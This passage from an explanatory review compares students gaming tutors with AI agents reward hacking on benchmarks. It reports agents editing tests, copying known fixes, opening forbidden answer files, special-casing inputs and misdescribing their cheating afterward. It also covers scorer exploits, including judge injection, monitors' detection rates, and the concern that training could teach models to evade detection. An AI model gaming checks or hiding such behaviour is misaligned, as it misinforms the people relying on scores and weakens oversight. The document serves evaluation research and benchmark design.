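| Code execution in the scorer | The scorer runs or interprets material from the agent | 2 |
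| Weak string matching | The scorer looks for certain words instead of a correct answer | 1 |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The scorer checks something easier than the task | 1 |
| Injection into a language-model judge | Text in the answer can sway the model that marks it | 0 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task does not require | 0 |

A tutor's bottom-out hint would count as an answer shipped with the test, although the tutor's designers put it there on purpose.

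BenchJack first maps how the benchmark runs and scores answers, including every point where the scorer handles something the agent can influence. It then goes through the eight classes and lists the flaws it finds. Finally, it writes a program that tries to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The program must start the benchmark the official way and use only the information and actions available to an ordinary agent, so it can't succeed by altering the benchmark beforehand.

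The audit found 219 flaws, and BenchJack's programs reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. A builder with limited time should probably start with the flaws that affect every task, since one of them can matter more than dozens of single-task flaws. Wang and colleagues also offer a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for inspecting a benchmark by hand. The last group of questions covers whether the builders have attacked their own test before releasing it.

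An audit shows which shortcuts are possible, but agents may behave very differently in practice. BenchJack was told to find a shortcut, whereas an agent in a normal evaluation is told to do the task. Still, some agents do take these shortcuts. According to Wang and colleagues, the developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, but the model had copied the known fix from the project's history for about a quarter of its correct answers.

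Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent repair the benchmarks, then ran BenchJack again. The repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones, much as some of Murray and VanLehn's students found another source of help when hints became slow. Only four of the repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. Small repairs tended to fail where the basic design was risky, such as when the agent and the scorer ran in the same process.

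The four better-designed benchmarks went through three rounds of attack and repair. The share of exploitable tasks fell below 10% in all four and to zero in two, WebArena and OSWorld, which test web browsing and desktop work. Zero means only that BenchJack found no more exploits. Claude Code drove both the attacks and the repairs, so an attacker that works differently might still find some.

### Held-out data as the external criterion

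Finding out whether a particular agent earned its score with the intended skill requires the equivalent of a post-test, because an audit can't show this. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) includes one in each of three tasks. The agent receives a table of data and has to write a program that predicts one column from the others. It can check its score on a public test set any number of times. The researchers keep back a second set, the held-out data, on which the planted shortcut does not work.

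In one task, many rows come from the same source, such as a single user. The value to predict for a row from user *e* is:

*y* = *β*ᵀ*x* + *b*ₑ + noise

Here *x* is the row's 50 features, *β*ᵀ*x* is the part that a program can learn from them, and *b*ₑ is the user's offset, which doesn't depend on the features. Suppose the learnable part is 3 and the offset is 5, so the user's values are all close to 8. A program that uses only the features, as intended, predicts 3 and is wrong by 5. But the same users appear in the training data and the public test, so a program that averages each user's known values will predict about 8. The held-out data contains only new users, so there are no known values to average.

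Another task hides the shortcut in near-copies of rows. The third has no pattern, because each answer is an independent coin flip. Its smallest version has 20 rows in the public test, and a program that guesses at random has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right. An agent that tries 50 unrelated programs and keeps the best has about a 65% chance of scoring that well. The agent is guessing systematically, with a scorer in place of the tutor's red marking. On held-out data, the winning program would fall back to about 50%.

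Prasad and colleagues tested seven agents. Half the runs included a warning against shortcuts of this kind.

| Agent | Runs with reward hacking, no warning | With the warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51% | 59% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21% | 21% |
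| All | 60% | 54% |

Kimi K2.5 looks much more honest than the others, but a low rate can also mean that an agent barely attempted the task. Kimi K2.5 recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs, and its rate was 47% in the runs where it recorded some.

On the two tasks that ask for a number, the prediction error was typically 1.005 higher on held-out data than on the public test in runs with reward hacking, and only 0.012 higher in the others. The language models that labeled the runs had already been given the held-out scores, so Prasad and colleagues treat this difference as a check that the labels are coherent, not as independent evidence for them. The tutor researchers had a similar problem when they used students' learning to decide which gaming was harmful.

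Some of these labels are also debatable. Averaging a user's past values is sensible if the program will serve the same users again. In the version without a warning, the agent was told only to get the best score and had little reason to expect new users. The runs with the warning are therefore better evidence of misbehaviour, and their rate was still 54%. The held-out gap is useful whatever the agent was trying to do, because it measures how far the public score overstates the program's performance on new data.

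### Planting the shortcut to make the label reliable

A researcher who plants a shortcut knows where it is, so the test can often record its use directly.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the checks in two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, to contradict the written instructions. For example, if the instructions imply that a function should turn 2 into 4, an altered check might require 5. The agents were told to follow the instructions, so a program could pass only by violating them, for instance by editing the check or treating that one input as a special case. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of altered SWE-bench tasks, and four other models passed between 39% and 70%. On the altered LiveCodeBench problems, which are short, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%.

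The label is reliable only when the altered task contains a real contradiction. Zhong and colleagues checked their altered SWE-bench tasks against known correct fixes and against unfixed programs, and discarded 8.8% of one type of task and 3.4% of the other. They couldn't run this check on LiveCodeBench because it has no standard solutions.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) placed text games inside a small file system containing planted shortcuts. In single-player games, the agent might find the answer in a hidden file or a bug in the game's code. In two-player games, it might find a file with the opponent's instructions, or one that lets it add to them. The software automatically flags each use of a shortcut. Across 12 models, the average rate of shortcut use was 17%, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Models exploited the planted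 bugs in 35% of runs but added to the opponent's instructions in only 4%.

These labels are perfectly repeatable, but they can still be wrong. The prompt for the word game Wordle doesn't forbid the agent to read other files, and Roth and colleagues concede that an agent might open one out of curiosity. A weak model might also trigger a bug by accident. The rates for single models are also imprecise, because each model had only 25 runs with planted bugs. With that few runs, an observed rate of 28% is compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 48%.

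In *CHEATBENCH*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the ambiguity about what is allowed. Each task makes clear that the agent should do its own work, contains a planted clue that leads to the answer, and specifies which act counts as cheating. In one task, a contest of visual and geographical knowledge, the agent has to work out where a photograph was taken. The photo's metadata names a file with the coordinates. Noticing the metadata is fine, but trying to open the file counts as cheating, even if the attempt fails.

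| Agent | Average over ten categories | Lowest category | Highest category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% | 62% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 0% | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 2% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 0% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 5% | 100% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 11% | 100% |

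One of the ten categories is sycophancy, which is scored by how far an agent shifts its probability estimates towards the user's opinion. Because this score is not a share of runs, the averages are not quite cheating rates.

These figures probably overstate how often the agents would cheat on an ordinary test, because several of the tasks can't be passed honestly. The checker for a jigsaw-counting task rejects the true number of pieces, and the one for creative writing passes only text that nearly matches another candidate's. The agent can observe only that its attempts keep failing. CheatBench therefore comes closer to measuring what an agent does when honest work isn't succeeding and an answer is available. Phan and colleagues also warn that an agent with a low score might still take opportunities to cheat other than the ones planted in the test.

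### Judges, monitors and the agent's own account

Real benchmarks contain shortcuts that nobody planted, so people also need detectors that can recognise a shortcut in a log. Language models are now much better at this than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were at labelling tutor logs, but their accuracy still depends on the task. Prasad and colleagues used two models as judges, and the agreement between them (kappa) was 0.87 overall but 0.52 on the coin-flip task. In that task, agents often read answers they were not supposed to use, and the judges had to decide whether the final program depended on those answers.

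Zhong and colleagues tested monitors on known cases of cheating. The monitors caught 86–89% of these on short LiveCodeBench problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench, where the agent works across many files. A builder who tested a monitor only on the short problems would badly overestimate it, as the tutor researchers did when they moved a detector to a new lesson.

Asking an agent about its behaviour is not a reliable way to identify cheating. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, these included cybersecurity tests of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, in which GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI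 model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, when AISI asked the models afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

The text an agent writes while it works is more informative. Prasad and colleagues used another language model to check the runs that both judges labelled as reward hacking for signs that the agent had recognised the shortcut. For six of the seven agents, it found such signs in at least 88% of these runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly questioned the shortcut's validity in 35% of its runs but still submitted the result.

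### Does the rate belong to the agent or to the test?

Four models appear in both BaitBench and the planted games.

| Model | BaitBench | Hack-Verifiable Environments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50% | 9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21% | 19% |

The models' cheating rates and their ranking both differ between BaitBench and the games. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest rate of the four in BaitBench and almost the lowest in the games. Anyone who quotes a single cheating rate for a model therefore needs to say which test it came from.

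Baker asked whether the lesson or the student better predicts gaming, and CheatBench's published rates allow a similar calculation. Excluding sycophancy, they cover 81 combinations of agent and category. The agent alone explains about 37% of the variation in cheating rates and the category alone about 24%, compared with about 10% each by chance. The remaining 39% comes from particular pairings and sampling error. For instance, Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in every run of the office-work task but in only 2% of board games. These shares would change with a different choice of agents or tasks, but knowing only which agents or which tasks are bad would not be enough to predict where cheating occurs.

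The agent also includes a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and passes messages back and forth. When Phan and colleagues moved Muse Spark 1.3 from its developer's harness to a general one, its average rate rose from 42% to 97%. GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed, going from 52% to 49%. BaitBench found no significant effect of the harness for the two models it checked.

### What makes agents take the shortcut more or less often

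Tutor researchers planned an experiment on the lesson features that encourage gaming but seem never to have published it. Such experiments are much easier with agents, because a researcher can run the same model on two versions of a task.

Roth and colleagues made three games progressively harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, and most models took the planted shortcuts more often as the difficulty rose. This fits Baker and colleagues' suggestion that students game the steps they find hardest. Repeated failure seems to have a similar effect. When Zhong and colleagues let agents submit again after seeing which checks had failed, honest performance on ordinary SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, while cheating on one set of the impossible tasks rose from 33% to 38%.

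The wording of the task can have a much larger effect. In a chess test, agents read that the test would measure their ability to beat the best chess programs. Phan and colleagues changed that sentence to refer to "chess ability with other players". The share of games in which GPT-6 Astra consulted a chess engine available in the test environment then fell from 90% to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's share fell from 30% to zero, with 20 games in each condition. The test scored any use of the engine as cheating, but Phan and colleagues say it was unclear whether such help was allowed. No agent can beat the best programs on its own, so one told to try might reasonably have thought the engine was a permitted tool.

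Telling agents to be honest works well for some of them. Phan and colleagues added one of two reminders to their tasks.

| Agent | No reminder | Told to do its own work | Told "Don't cheat!" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 4% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 16% | 13% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 80% | 59% |

A benchmark builder can add such a sentence with almost no effort, but shouldn't rely on it. BaitBench's longer warning reduced the rate by only 6 percentage points. Phan and colleagues also argue that a reminder changes what the test measures, since people who use agents at work rarely list everything they consider dishonest.

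Students tended to stop gaming only while a teacher was nearby, but agents in CheatBench cheated more often when they voiced a suspicion that their honesty was being tested. They cheated in 75% of those runs and in 62% of the others. This doesn't show that suspicion encourages cheating, because an agent that never finds the bait can neither suspect it nor take it, and any such run falls in the second group.

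Limiting what an agent can access is a more dependable way to prevent cheating than telling it not to cheat. When Zhong and colleagues hid the checks, cheating fell almost to zero, but agents also did worse on ordinary tasks, where the checks are useful for honest work too. Giving agents read-only access to the checks restored their performance on those tasks and stopped them from editing the checks, but they could still write code that treated the tested inputs as special cases.

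Another change was to give the agent an acceptable way to stop. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by reporting that it contained an error and needed human attention. On one set of impossible tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 responded much less. The loss in honest performance was fairly small. Tutors rarely offer such an option, since a student who can't do a step must usually get it right somehow before going on.

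### Three scores for one model

Shortcuts will survive in some benchmarks, and whoever reports the score must decide how to count the runs that used them. The choice matters little for some measures, but it changes IQuest-Coder-V1's score by up to 20 points. The model copied a quarter of its correct answers. Its score is 81% if those answers count, about 77% if those tasks are dropped, and 61% if they are counted as failures, assuming that it copied only on tasks it got right.

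It can matter far more for a time horizon, which METR uses to summarise an agent's ability. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. The hours describe human working time, not how long the agent runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

Suppose an agent succeeds honestly on 70% of four-hour tasks. On ten 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly twice, fails twice and takes a shortcut six times. If the shortcuts count as failures, its success rate at 16 hours is 20%. Its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, is then about seven hours if success falls evenly each time the length doubles. If the shortcuts are dropped, two successes in four runs remain, so the horizon is 16 hours, though this is based on very little data. If the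 shortcuts count as successes, the rate at 16 hours is 80%. The agent's success rate then never drops to 50%, so the horizon can only be guessed, because it lies beyond the longest tasks the agent attempted.

METR (2026) faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR counts a score improvement as cheating if it comes from a bug in the test environment or from a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

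| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Scored that way, GPT-5.6 Sol is about level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting cheating as success would put it far ahead of every model METR had measured.

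The middle figure has by far the widest interval, because dropping the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* counts only five tasks of 16 hours or more among the 228 in METR's collection.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend in AI to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. The other benchmarks may also have had shortcuts, so they are a weaker outside check than a post-test. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post, although METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

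With an agent, researchers have a better option than any of the three scores. They can close the shortcut and run the task again with an agent that has no memory of the first attempt, whereas a student would remember the problem.

### Where students and agents differ

The parallel between gaming students and reward-hacking agents is an inference from two separate bodies of research. The papers on BaitBench, CheatBench and Hack-Verifiable Environments do not cite work on tutors. Roth and colleagues come closest when they note that a child learning the Tower of Hanoi puzzle may mistakenly place a large disk on a smaller one, even after someone has explained that the rules forbid it. They think capable models rarely break rules by mistake in this way, since the models often mention the rules in their written reasoning just before breaking them.

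Speed is a less useful sign of gaming in agents than in students. A student who answers in two seconds is guessing, but agents act quickly all the time, and one may take a shortcut only after a lot of honest work. In a CheatBench run, Claude Opus 5 had seven protein designs rejected before it looked for a colleague's designs. It wrote that it should not look at them, then opened the file in its next action. This would show up in a record of the files the agent opened, but a rule based on pauses would miss it. The nearest equivalent of a student's speed may be how much reasoning an answer took, and Roth and colleagues cite a 2025 detector built on that idea.

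Gaming also harms different people in the two settings. A student who games a step loses the chance to learn it. An ordinary test doesn't change the model behind an agent, so the agent loses nothing by taking a shortcut, but the people who rely on the score are misinformed. Wang and colleagues describe buyers who can't tell a solved task from an exploited one, and researchers who pursue a method that won for the wrong reason.

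Students also game as individuals. In the 2004 classrooms, observers saw 24% of them game at least once, and each distorted only their own results. But every run of an agent uses the same model, so a habit can appear in all of them. Grok 4.7 cheated in every run in six of CheatBench's ten categories. Averaging a hundred such runs gives a very precise score that doesn't measure the intended skill. Most habits are less fixed. In 43% of BaitBench runs, the agent did not use the shortcut, and the same agent could use it on one task but not on another with the same structure.

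The habit seems to strengthen when an agent has a memory of its earlier games. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row and found that a model that had once used the hidden answer almost always did so again. They call this "addictive", but a simpler explanation is that the shortcut takes less effort once the location of the answer file is in the model's memory.

The most serious difference arises when developers use a test's score to train the model. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that agents commonly learn to exploit flawed scores during training, and distinguishes this from shortcuts that a finished model takes in use, many of which may have begun in training. Training can make a rare shortcut common. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut in 5% of its attempts and always gets the reward, while its honest attempts succeed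 20% of the time. Shortcuts then make up 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20), or about 21%, of the rewarded attempts. If each round of training makes the agent's next attempts resemble the rewarded ones, the share of shortcuts rises to 21% after one round, 57% after two and 87% after three.

Real training is more complicated, and the agent's honest skill would normally improve during it. If honest attempts succeeded 80% of the time, the first round would raise the share of gaming attempts only from 5% to about 6%. Hard tasks with an open shortcut are therefore the most dangerous ones to train on. A student may also game more once it has worked for her, but schools don't deliberately train her to repeat whatever earned the most marks.

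Training can also teach an agent to hide its cheating. Students have a reason to avoid a detector once the tutor reacts to it, and a model comes under similar pressure if its developers penalise the cheating they detect. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also have caught worse behaviour. METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to evade detection. Outside testers can't rule this out with the usual pre-release tests, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.
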